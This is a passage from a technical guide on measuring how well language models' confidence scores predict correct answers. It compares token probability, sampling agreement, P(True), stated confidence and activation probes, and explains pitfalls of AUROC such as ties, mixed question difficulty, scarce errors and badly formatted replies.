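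Judges also make errors. Their verdicts vary with the prompt, the model and even between runs, and with a single judge the standard deviation of the resulting AUROC could reach .04. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and averaging, and found that using four judges roughly halved the variation. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to grade answers and to produce confidence scores, because its errors in the two tasks could be correlated.

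The original GPT-judge could cause the same problem on TruthfulQA, because it tends to reject correct answers that are long and qualified. Pairing it with the probability of the whole answer risks the result in the table above.

### A procedure for choosing the version and the grader

The choice of version should follow from what the result is for, and the grader from the version. A workable order is:

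1. Use free generation to study the answers that users of a chat product would see. Use the binary version to compare many confidence scores cheaply and without a grader, and report results for both the full 790 pairs and TruthfulQA-476. Keep MC1 for comparison with older work, and do not use MC2 for calibration.
2. Before looking at any confidence scores, set aside outdated questions and those where declining to answer is correct. Decide how to treat abstentions and hedges. The simplest rule is to leave abstentions out, report their number, and grade the claim in a hedged answer as if the hedge were absent.
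3. For free answers, give a judge model the question and the true and false references, and let it choose between "correct", "wrong" and "no answer". Pick a judge from a different family than the model under test.
4. Have people grade a random sample without seeing the model's name or its confidence. With 200 answers and 90% agreement, the margin of error on that agreement is about 4 percentage points. Compare the judge's mistakes on short and long answers, and on answers with high and low confidence.
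5. Calculate AUROC with several judges, and include the length of the answer as one of the scores. If length does nearly as well as a proposed method, check both against the human labels before drawing a conclusion.

The fourth step is the one most worth doing. With 90% overall agreement, the grading mistakes would be harmless if they were random, but they could determine the ranking if most of them were on long answers.

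### What a second benchmark adds

Results on TruthfulQA alone cannot show whether a model is overconfident in general or only about popular misconceptions, where confidence scores tend to work worse. Testing the model on ordinary questions as well can distinguish these cases. If it is badly calibrated on both sets of questions, misconceptions are not the main cause.

TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, is a good first choice because its answers are short and it lists several accepted forms of each. Grading by matching text therefore works much better than on TruthfulQA. SciQ, a set of science exam questions, comes with one correct answer and three false ones, so a researcher can ask each question both with and without the options, as Kim and Kang did. Comparing the results shows how much of a model's confidence comes from seeing the options.

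MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with up to ten options per question. Guessing succeeds less often than with four options, and a strong model still makes enough mistakes for AUROC to be informative. SimpleQA has short factual questions with answers that two independent sources support. Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe it as harder than older sets such as TriviaQA, where scores have levelled off. SimpleQA also grades unattempted questions as a separate category, so abstentions never count as correct.

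## Getting a confidence score for each answer

Measuring calibration means comparing each answer's grade with a confidence score. The six common ways to get that score differ in how much computation and access to the model they require.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| Sampling agreement | Text only | Several more full answers |
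| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short prompt |
| Stated number | Text only | A few tokens or one short prompt |
| Stated phrase | Text only | A few tokens or one short prompt |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations and a graded training set | Almost none after training |

### Token confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the answer $y$ to question $x$ has $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

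$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In practice, software sums the logarithms of the token probabilities, so this version is often called summed token probability. It falls with every extra token, which causes the length bias described in the previous section. The length-averaged version divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

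A long answer no longer scores low just because it is long. But when most of the tokens are predictable, one improbable word can now have little effect on the score, and that word may determine whether the answer is true.

Both versions also depend on wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that if a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability even when the model strongly favors the claim.

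Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single label. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) divides the log-probabilities of the option labels by a constant called the temperature, then converts them back into probabilities that sum to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The temperatures that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions ranged from 3.4 to 7.8 across four models, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme.

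Token confidence takes little compute, but not every provider returns the probabilities. Kumaran could get them for only two of four reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Even when available, the probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of confidence in these models, because by then they often give one option nearly all the probability. On two question sets, Kumaran therefore stopped the reasoning at 95% of its length and read the option probabilities there. This was too early on a harder set, where Gemini 3 Flash had often not settled on an answer. Stopping at 95% gave an AUROC of about .52, compared with .58 at the end of the reasoning.

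### Sampling agreement

For sampling agreement, the researcher asks the same question $K$ times with random sampling switched on and groups the answers by meaning, usually with a judge model. If $\hat{a}$ is the most common answer, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

If seven of ten sampled answers match, the confidence score is 0.7. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) used ten samples because twenty did not meaningfully improve calibration for GPT-3.5.

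Sampling ten short answers takes little compute, but a reasoning model generates a full chain of reasoning for each sample. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample, so ten samples could take up to 600,000 tokens for one question. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks to see how much the extra samples help. The table gives average AUROC. For stated confidence with several samples, they averaged the confidences given with the most common answer.

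| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | .713 | .738 | .685 |
| Agreement | 2 | .706 | .666 | .633 |
| Agreement | 8 | .794 | .755 | .713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | .814 | .783 | .726 |
| Average of the two | 2 | .842 | .802 | .749 |

Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either one with eight. This is probably because agreement between two samples can only be .5 or 1, and stated confidence breaks the many ties. Raising the number of samples from two to eight improved the combined score by only .018 to .042 and took four times the compute. For a reasoning model, taking two samples with stated confidence is therefore much more efficient than taking eight without it.

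### P(True)

P(True) uses a second prompt, which shows the model the question and a proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. The score is the probability of "True" as a share of the two:

$$\text{P(True)} = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

Tian and colleagues credit this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The model only has to choose between two words, so probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same claim. If a provider hides token probabilities, a researcher can ask several times and count how often the model replies "True", as Tian and colleagues did.

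### A stated number

Lin, Hilton and Evans, who also wrote TruthfulQA, were the first to show that a model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each followed by GPT-3's answer and a confidence level equal to GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type.

They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of .220, better than token confidence (.374) or giving every answer the same confidence (.341). But on multiplication and division, stated confidence scored .155, worse than token confidence (.104) and about the same as giving every answer the same confidence (.153).

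A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chat models could give useful confidence scores without special training. They compared several prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat. These models are now old, but researchers still have to choose between the same prompts.

One choice is whether to ask for the answer and the number together or in two turns. Another is whether to ask for one guess or several, each with its own probability. If there are several, the guess with the highest probability becomes the answer. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the set of science exam questions, these choices changed ECE a great deal:

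| ECE on SciQ | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and number together | .234 | .132 | .065 |
| Number in a second turn | .340 | .169 | .130 |

Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses because psychology research had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. This mostly improved the scale of the confidence scores. Their measure of how well confidence selects the answers to keep rose only from .744 with one guess to .763 with four, when the model gave its guesses and confidence in one turn. Asking for more guesses can also change which answer comes first, so part of any difference may come from the answers rather than the confidence. Step-by-step reasoning before the guess did not noticeably improve calibration.

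Using two turns is better for comparing methods, despite the higher ECE here, because the answer is fixed before the model gives its confidence. The researcher can then score the same answer with token confidence, P(True) and every wording of the confidence prompt. Kumaran did this with a separate call that showed the model its previous answer. For a product, one turn is cheaper, and asking for several guesses is worth testing.

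The remaining choice is between a scale of 0 to 1 and one of 0 to 100. A bare "1" means certainty on the first scale and a 1% chance on the second, so the prompt should state the range, and the researcher should reject replies outside it. A scale of 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, though Dai and Wang's results showed that models rarely make them.

### A stated phrase

The model can also express its confidence by choosing a phrase from a list instead of giving a number. Tian and colleagues converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. The first used the average probability that 123 survey respondents assigned to each phrase, such as .95 for "almost certain", .70 for "likely" and .50 for "about even". The second used how often the model was right on a set of graded questions when it chose each phrase. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, ECE was .166 with the survey values and .064 with the values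 from graded questions.

The fitted values are better for predicting whether an answer is right, but they hide a communication problem. If a model is right 60% of the time when it uses "almost certain", converting the phrase to .60 helps a program but not a person who reads the phrase. Measuring that problem requires the survey values.

Kumaran reduced the ambiguity by printing a range beside each of ten phrases, such as .8 to .9 for "highly likely", and used the midpoint of the range as the score. These phrases are all replies to a direct request for confidence, so hedges in ordinary answers need a different method.

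### A probe on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an answer is right. To build one, a researcher:

1. runs the model on graded questions and saves the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token;
2. trains a logistic regression to predict the grades, which gives weights $w$ and a constant $b$;
3. computes $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$ for each new answer and uses it as the confidence score.

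Kumaran took activations from the token just after the answer and tested a probe on each layer with five-fold cross-validation, so that no question was used for both training and testing. On about 2,000 questions, the best probe for Gemma 4 31B had an AUROC of about .66. Token confidence, a stated number and a stated phrase together achieved roughly the same AUROC.

The probe adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial products don't offer. It also inherits any flaws in its training data. For example, the probes that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA did badly when the wording and length cues that usually indicate a correct answer indicated a wrong one instead.

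### One question, five scores

Suppose a model answers "You may get arthritis" when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. This answer is false. The values in this example are invented.

The model gives the four words, each a single token, probabilities of .50, .40, .80 and .90. Their product is .14, and their geometric mean, the length-averaged probability, is .62. The product is low mainly because the model could have started the answer differently, for example with "It can cause arthritis".

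The researcher then samples ten answers. Seven say arthritis in various wordings, two say that nothing in particular happens, and one says that your fingers become weaker. Agreement is .70. In the true-or-false check, "True" has a probability of .54 and "False" .36, so P(True) is .54/.90 = .60. The model replies 90 when asked for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

| Score | Value | What it measures |
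|---|---|---|
| Summed token probability | .14 | How likely the model is to write exactly this sentence |
| Length-averaged token probability | .62 | How predictable each word is, given the words before it |
| Sampling agreement | .70 | How often the model gives an answer with this meaning |
| P(True) | .60 | How strongly the model favors "True" over "False" for this answer |
| Stated number | .90 | Which number the model writes when asked for a probability |

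None of the five scores directly measures the chance that the answer is correct. Each may still predict it, but only a test on many graded answers can show how well. For this one answer, the summed probability seems best because it is the lowest, but it would also be low for a correct sentence of the same length.

### This answer or this question

The ten samples also show that "confidence" can refer to either the model's expected success rate on a question or the chance that a particular answer is correct. Two of the ten answers are correct, so the expected success rate on this question is about .20. The chance of being correct is 0 for "You may get arthritis" and 1 for "Nothing in particular happens". The agreement of .70 measures how often the model gives its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right, so it is neither kind of confidence.

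Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define the success rate on question $x$ as

$$\mu(x) = P(\text{a randomly sampled answer to } x \text{ is correct}).$$

A response-level score estimates whether one particular answer is correct, while a question-level score estimates $\mu$. For a score $s$, the question-level Brier score is the average of $(s-\mu)^2$ over the questions. If $s$ depends only on the question, the expected response-level Brier score exceeds the question-level one by the average of $\mu(1-\mu)$, which corresponds to the term $p(1-p)$ in the first section's expected penalty.

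In the example, a score of .20 is perfect at the question level, but its expected response-level Brier score is still .16. Only a score that changes with the answer could lower that expected Brier score.

Ordinary calibration tests can miss this difference. *Calibration Is Not Enough* includes a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. One simulated score is the success rate on the question. It ignores the answer, but has an ECE of .01 and an AUROC of .83. Such a score can separate easy questions from hard ones, but it gives "You may get arthritis" and "Nothing in particular happens" the same confidence.

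Which kind to use depends on the decision. Someone reading an answer needs to know whether that answer is right. A system that decides in advance whether to pass a question to a stronger model, or how many attempts to make, needs the success rate $\mu$. For example, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-\mu)^k$. Yang and colleagues predicted this chance for 64 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was correct had a mean squared error of .154, compared with .013 for a probe that estimated $\mu$ from the question alone.

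Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question to measure $\mu$, which keeps the standard error at or below .05. With ten samples, it can reach .16. They also adapted the usual methods to score questions without an answer. For P(True), they asked the model whether it could answer the question correctly, and the stated number also refers to the question. Their results are therefore not comparable with response-level results for methods of the same name. No method was best for every model. On TriviaQA, the probe had a question-level Brier score of .110 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, compared with .184 for stated numbers recalibrated on graded questions. For gpt-oss-20b, the recalibrated numbers were better, at .081 against .103 for the probe.

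### Whether scores change when they should

An answer's confidence score should stay the same if only the wording of the prompt changes, and it should usually change if the answer's meaning does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* tests five methods against both requirements, using nine models and 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets. It leaves out sampling agreement.

To test the effect of rewording prompts, the experiment used ten versions of the instruction that asks for an answer. For stated confidence, it used seven versions of the confidence prompt, including three numerical scales and two lists of phrases. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores across versions. Stability applies the same formula to different wordings of one answer. Sensitivity measures how much further apart scores are for answers with different meanings than for answers with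 the same meaning. Higher is better in every column.

| Score | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-averaged token probability | .916 | .973 | .194 | .729 |
| The same, rescaled on graded answers | .984 | .994 | .045 | .766 |
| Stated confidence | .904 | .993 | .065 | .629 |
| P(True) | .939 | .985 | .229 | .774 |
| Separate classifier trained on graded answers | .987 | .992 | .072 | .754 |
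| Random numbers | .728 | .754 | .091 | .489 |

A robustness of .904 means that stated confidence varied across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, OLMo-2 7B, the standard deviation was 25 points. On one question about a children's television series, GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from .05 to .95 depending on the prompt. Changing the numerical scale or replacing "probability" with "confidence" generally had less effect than switching to a list of phrases.

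Stated confidence also responded little to changes in an answer's meaning, and on average it was less sensitive to them than random numbers were. When asked about the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave a confidence between .85 and .95 for every answer in the example, including drama, rap, rock and reggae.

The sensitivity figures depend on how widely a method spreads its scores. Rescaling token probabilities with a single fitted curve brings the scores for two answers closer together but normally keeps them in the same order. Sensitivity fell from .194 to .045 even though the rescaled scores still distinguished the answers. The narrower range also makes robustness look better, and a score that never changed would have perfect robustness and stability. The poor result for stated confidence is more convincing because its AUROC was also low.

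### Confidence and the decision to commit

A model's stated confidence may respond to something other than whether its answer is correct. Kumaran tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and, in a separate call, rated its confidence. It then received its answer again and had to either show it to a user or abstain. The confidence prompt did not mention this later choice.

The main comparison is between two AUROCs for the same confidence score. The usual one measures how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the second measures how well it separates answers the model commits to from those it withholds. For Qwen3 235B without reasoning, on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, the model's stated confidence number had an AUROC of .63 for correctness and .88 for the decision to commit or withhold. Token confidence had .73 for correctness and .67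 for the decision.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of .16. The combinations covered eight models, four of them reasoning models. The average difference for token confidence in the four non-reasoning models was only .015, though it reached .14 for Gemma 3 27B on SimpleQA.

Stated confidence could show this difference even if it contained only evidence about correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, its confidence will predict abstention very well, even if it is only a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. Kumaran therefore used a regression to remove the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remaining part of the phrase ratings still predicted abstention, with a median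 AUROC of .64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of .49.

That argument relies on the assumption that token confidence captures most of the available evidence about correctness. The assumption is reasonable for the non-reasoning models, where token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence did. It is weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of seven cases.

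Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of .94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only .66. Shifting the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

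Stated confidence still predicted correctness to some extent, with AUROCs between .51 and .68 in the non-reasoning models. But a high score may mostly indicate that the model would give the same answer to a user, which is little help if the answer is a misconception. Neither this experiment nor the rewording test used TruthfulQA, so the size of both effects on its questions is unknown.

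## What an AUROC figure can hide

Most comparisons of confidence scores, including many in the previous section, rely on AUROC. A biased grader or telltale wording in the answers can distort it. Even with correct labels, AUROC can be high for a score that barely helps anyone find errors, and it can change with choices that papers often don't report, such as how to count ties.

### Ties between right and wrong answers

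Stated confidence takes few distinct values, so a right answer and a wrong one often tie. In the ten-answer example, where 8 of the 24 right-wrong pairs tie, counting ties as losses instead of half-wins lowers AUROC from .625 to .458, which looks worse than chance. Counting them as wins raises it to .792. In general, if a share $t$ of the pairs tie, counting ties as losses lowers AUROC by $t/2$ from the standard value, and counting them as wins raises it by the same amount.

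A researcher can accidentally report the highest or lowest AUROC that tied confidence scores allow. Suppose a script sorts the answers by confidence and leaves tied answers in their original order. If the file happens to list the right answers first, the script ranks every right answer above the wrong answers tied with it, which produces the highest AUROC.

Adding a tiny random number to each score also breaks the ties. On average this gives each tie half credit, but a single draw can be far off. In the ten-answer example, the AUROC has a standard deviation of about .07 around a mean of .625. Counting ties as half gives that mean directly, so adding noise is useful only when the software cannot handle ties, and then only if the results are averaged over many draws.

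Many tied answers don't always make many tied pairs. Brom tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options and rounds its probabilities to two decimals. On 1,000 English requests, it gave 780 answers a probability of 1.00. Of those, 776 were right and 4 were wrong, so ties at 1.00 make up about 8% of all pairs between a right and a wrong answer. Breaking those ties could move the model's AUROC of .894 by only about .04 in either direction.

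A more worrying case is a model that has an AUROC above .5 but states maximum confidence in most of its wrong answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from .527 to .683 for the confidence numbers that small models stated, but these came from the 3 to 13% of replies that were below maximum confidence. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, reports 100% confidence on 90 of them and less on the other 10, all of which are wrong. Its AUROC is .60, yet 40 of its 50 errors are at maximum confidence, and a reader who trusts every answer given at 100% will be right only 56% of the time.

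Ties also complicate comparisons between a coarse score and a fine one. Suppose a second score orders the 16 untied pairs in the ten-answer example the same way as the first and orders 7 of the 8 tied pairs correctly. Its AUROC is .75, and its whole lead comes from breaking ties. *B-CARE* (2026) tests for this on a task where a model classifies the stance of 800 texts about COVID. The B-CARE score has seven possible values, while another score, LlamaProb, gave about 790 different values and had an AUROC .094 to .097 higher. Using LlamaProb only to break B-CARE's ties raised B-CARE's AUROC to about .77 to .79, so ties explain at least part of the gap.

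Breaking ties between confidence scores may hardly change AUROC even when it is useful in practice. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify the sentiment of short texts and state its confidence. The model used only eight different confidence values. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching 98% required moving to the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%. They then replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This gave at least 630 different values on each of four datasets, and rejecting 28.1% of the sentiment answers was enough to reach 98%. Average AUROC rose only from .661 to .670.

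Reports of AUROC for stated confidence should include the number of distinct confidence values and the share of tied pairs. If many pairs are tied, the confidence score offers few useful thresholds, whatever its AUROC.

### Questions of mixed difficulty

AUROC compares the score of every right answer with the score of every wrong one, even when the answers are to very different questions. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can therefore do well. The next table shows two invented scores for a model that gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 40 of 100 hard ones.

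| Score | Easy questions | Hard questions | AUROC within each set | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .9 for every answer | .4 for every answer | .50 | .775 |
| B | .6 if right, .5 if wrong | .9 if right, .8 if wrong | 1.00 | .407 |

Pooling the sets gives 130 right and 70 wrong answers, or 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 5,400 pairs, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong answer is to a hard one, and score A is always higher for the right answer. Score A is lower for the right answer in the 400 reverse pairs and tied in the 3,300 pairs within a set. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650)/9,100 = .775, although score A can't separate right from wrong answers within either set. Score B separates them perfectly within each set, but it is higher on the hard questions, so its pooled AUROC is below chance.

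*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) separates the two kinds of comparison when a model answers each question several times. Let $A_{\text{same}}$ be the AUROC over the $N_{\text{same}}$ pairs of answers to the same question and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the AUROC over the $N_{\text{diff}}$ pairs from different questions. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}\,A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}\,A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

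One score based on the model's raw token scores had an AUROC of .583 within questions and .801 between them. The pooled AUROC was .799, almost the same as the between-question value, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. AUROC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, and the 95% interval for the difference was above zero in 47 of them.

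The same thing can happen on TruthfulQA. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares three trained detectors that score several answers to each question. HARP's AUROC fell noticeably more than the other two detectors' when the comparison was restricted to answers to the same question. A method that gives one score per question always gets an AUROC of exactly .5 on this test, because all the answers to a question tie.

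A high pooled AUROC is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect its own mistakes, especially when a researcher combines TruthfulQA with easier trivia.

The same formula works for groups of questions when each question has one answer. TruthfulQA's 38 categories have only about 21 questions each, too few for separate AUROCs, but a researcher can count the pairs within each category and add them up. A researcher can also average the AUROCs of separate question sets. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) does this for a four-part benchmark instead of using the pooled value as its summary. That average gives a part with 250 questions, and its random variation, the same weight as a part with 1,480.

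### Too few errors

AUROC is the average, over all wrong answers, of the share of right answers that rank above each one. With eight wrong answers, it is an average of eight numbers, however many right answers there are. If one wrong answer moves from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, AUROC falls by about .06.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a widely used approximation of the standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers,

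$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Here $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random right answers both rank above a random wrong one, and $Q_2$ the chance that a random right answer ranks above two random wrong ones. The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors. For the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and a true AUROC of .60, the margin grows as follows.

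| Accuracy | Errors | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 409 | ±.04 |
| 80% | 163 | ±.05 |
| 95% | 41 | ±.08 |
| 99% | 8 | ±.18 |

With eight errors, a score with a true AUROC of .60 could easily have a measured AUROC of .45 or .75. The error rate also affects how many false alarms a score with a given AUROC produces, which matters in deployed products.

These margins are rough because the formula assumes a particular shape for the distributions of scores. For Jev's 38 errors in English, the formula gives a margin of ±.03. Brom's bootstrap interval, from .833 to .944, is nearly twice as wide. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the answers with replacement, recomputes AUROC each time and uses the spread of the results, so it doesn't assume a particular shape.

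A bootstrap cannot make up for having too few errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* uses 2,000 resamples and discards any that contain only right or only wrong answers, since AUROC is then undefined. If a set has a single error, about 37% of resamples will miss it. The rest contain one or more copies of that error, so the interval barely reflects how AUROC would change if the model had made a different mistake.

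Rewording a prompt can appear to matter when a model makes very few errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a paraphrase of the confidence prompt raised AUROC from .920 to .944 for a DeepSeek model that had made nine errors. For a Claude Sonnet model that had made eight, two variants of the prompt lowered AUROC from .959 to .927 and .909. A change in the rank of a single error could account for any of these differences.

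Too few right answers cause the same problem. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models that got only 12 and 5 of 200 TriviaQA questions right. For the model with 12, a simple baseline based on word sequences had an AUROC of .836, ahead of three more elaborate methods at .691 to .723, but the intervals overlapped. The widest interval in the experiment spanned .36. The paper's advance prediction was that the baseline would fall within the interval of at least one competing method for at least half of the models. Wide intervals make that prediction easy to confirm, so confirming it is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

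A paper's other measures sometimes show that errors are scarce. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tested confidence methods on half of TruthfulQA, about 408 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC ranged from .161 to .794, which looks like a large difference in quality. The results don't list accuracy, but AURC was between .001 and .007 for every method. One method had an AUROC of .513, close to a random order, and an AURC of .007. A random order gives an AURC equal to the error rate, so this suggests about three errors in the 408 questions.

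The other rows are consistent with even fewer errors. If there is one error among 408 answers, AUROC is the share of right answers ranked above it. An AUROC of .794 would imply an AURC of about .0006, and an AUROC of .161 would imply about .0045. The reported AURCs were .001 and .005. The whole range of AUROCs could therefore reflect where one to four errors happened to fall in the ranking.

AURC is always low when almost every answer counts as right, so the low AURCs need not be a sign that ranking is easy on TruthfulQA, which is how Abbasli and colleagues interpret them. The grading probably accepted nearly every answer, because an accuracy of about 99% is implausible for this model. The judge used by Calvo Figueras and colleagues rated the similar Llama 3 8B truthful on only 66% of the questions.

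This would also change what their calibration results mean. They attribute an ECE of .412 for GPT-4o to confident false claims. The AURC in that row is .002, which is possible only if fewer than about 7% of the answers counted as wrong. If both measures use the same labels, most of the calibration error must come from confidence that was too low.

### Methods that choose different answers

AUROC compares two confidence scores fairly only if both apply to the same answers, and some confidence methods also choose the answer. Tian and colleagues used the most common of ten samples for sampling agreement, a single sample for P(True), and the model's highest-rated guess for stated confidence, so each score was tested on a different set of mistakes.

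A method that chooses better answers can have a lower AUROC. Suppose method A answers 100 questions with the results in the first row below. Method B corrects all 20 of A's low-confidence errors and is as confident in the new answers as in the others.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 at .9 | 20 at .9, 20 at .5 | 60% | .75 |
| B | 80 at .9 | 20 at .9 | 80% | .50 |

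Method A has the better AUROC because it makes 20 extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Even if it declines to answer those 20 questions, only 75% of its remaining answers are right. Method B answers every question and gets 80% right, so it is the better choice for a user even though it cannot rank its answers.

The remedy is to compute every score on the same set of answers. Kim and Kang compared stated and token confidence this way and estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, calculating the difference between the two AUROCs on the same questions in each resample. This usually gives a narrower interval than treating the AUROCs as independent, because a question that is hard for one score is often hard for the other.

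The answers can still differ because of how ties are broken. Ghinassi and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and had every method score the most common one. When answers tied for most common, each method used its own score to choose between them, so the methods could have been grading different answers to the same question. Such ties occurred on 28.9% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 14.2% for MiniCPM-o 4.5. Choosing one of the tied answers at random and using it for every method would avoid this.

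Comparisons between models have the same problem, and holding the answers fixed cannot solve it because each model makes different mistakes. It is more useful to compare how many questions each model can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

### Badly formatted replies

A confidence score may pick up signs that a model failed to follow instructions. Those failures often go with wrong answers, so detecting them raises AUROC without showing that the score tracks the model's uncertainty.

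*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro. One of its confidence scores came from a judge model that rated how certain each reply sounded, paying particular attention to hedges. With this score, Qwen3-0.6B had a higher AUROC than the much larger Qwen3-32B (.763 against .705), although it answered only 25% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% for the larger model. When the models stated their own confidence as a number, the larger model had the higher AUROC (.689 against .526).

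Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of doubt. The judge tended to rate such replies as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong.

Badly formatted replies can raise AUROC substantially. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, and 40 of its 75 wrong replies are badly formatted. The judge gives those 40 a confidence of .1 and the other 60 replies, 35 of which are wrong, a confidence of .9. AUROC is then (40 + 17.5)/75 = .77, close to the figure for Qwen3-0.6B, although among the well-formatted replies it is .5, the level of chance.

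Dropping unusable replies doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result then covers only the questions on which a model followed the format, and those differ from model to model. Tao and colleagues excluded replies from which a script could not extract an answer or a confidence score. This removed 17% of replies on average, and up to 5,000 of the 12,032 for Qwen3-0.6B.

Researchers can check this directly by using the format as a confidence score, with 1 for a reply that follows the instructions and 0 for one that does not. In the calculation above, this score would also get an AUROC of .77, showing that the judge had added nothing. Researchers should also report AUROC for the well-formatted replies alone, along with the number of failures.

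Format failures may account for some of the advantage that Tao and colleagues found for judging hedges. Averaged over all 80 models, judging hedges had an AUROC roughly 10% higher than the next best method. But for GPT-4.1, the judge's score and the model's stated number both had an AUROC of .748, and for DeepSeek's reasoning model the stated number had the higher AUROC, .776 against .741.

### Two measures called AUC

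Papers on confidence use "AUC", the area under a curve, for at least two different curves. It often means AUROC, but Tian and colleagues use it for the area under a plot of accuracy against coverage, the share of questions the model answers when it starts with its most confident answers. Higher is still better, but .5 has no special meaning. If the confidence scores are random, accuracy is about the same at every coverage, so the area equals the model's overall accuracy.

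This matters most for TruthfulQA, where many of their figures are below .5. For GPT-3.5, sampling agreement had an AUC of .418, compared with .869 on TriviaQA. If .418 is an AUROC, wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. If it is an area under the accuracy-coverage curve, it is worse than random for a model that was right on 50% of the questions but better than random for one that was right on 30%.

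Accuracy also limits how high the area can go. For a large set of questions and an accuracy of $a$, a perfect order gives

$$a\,(1 - \ln a).$$

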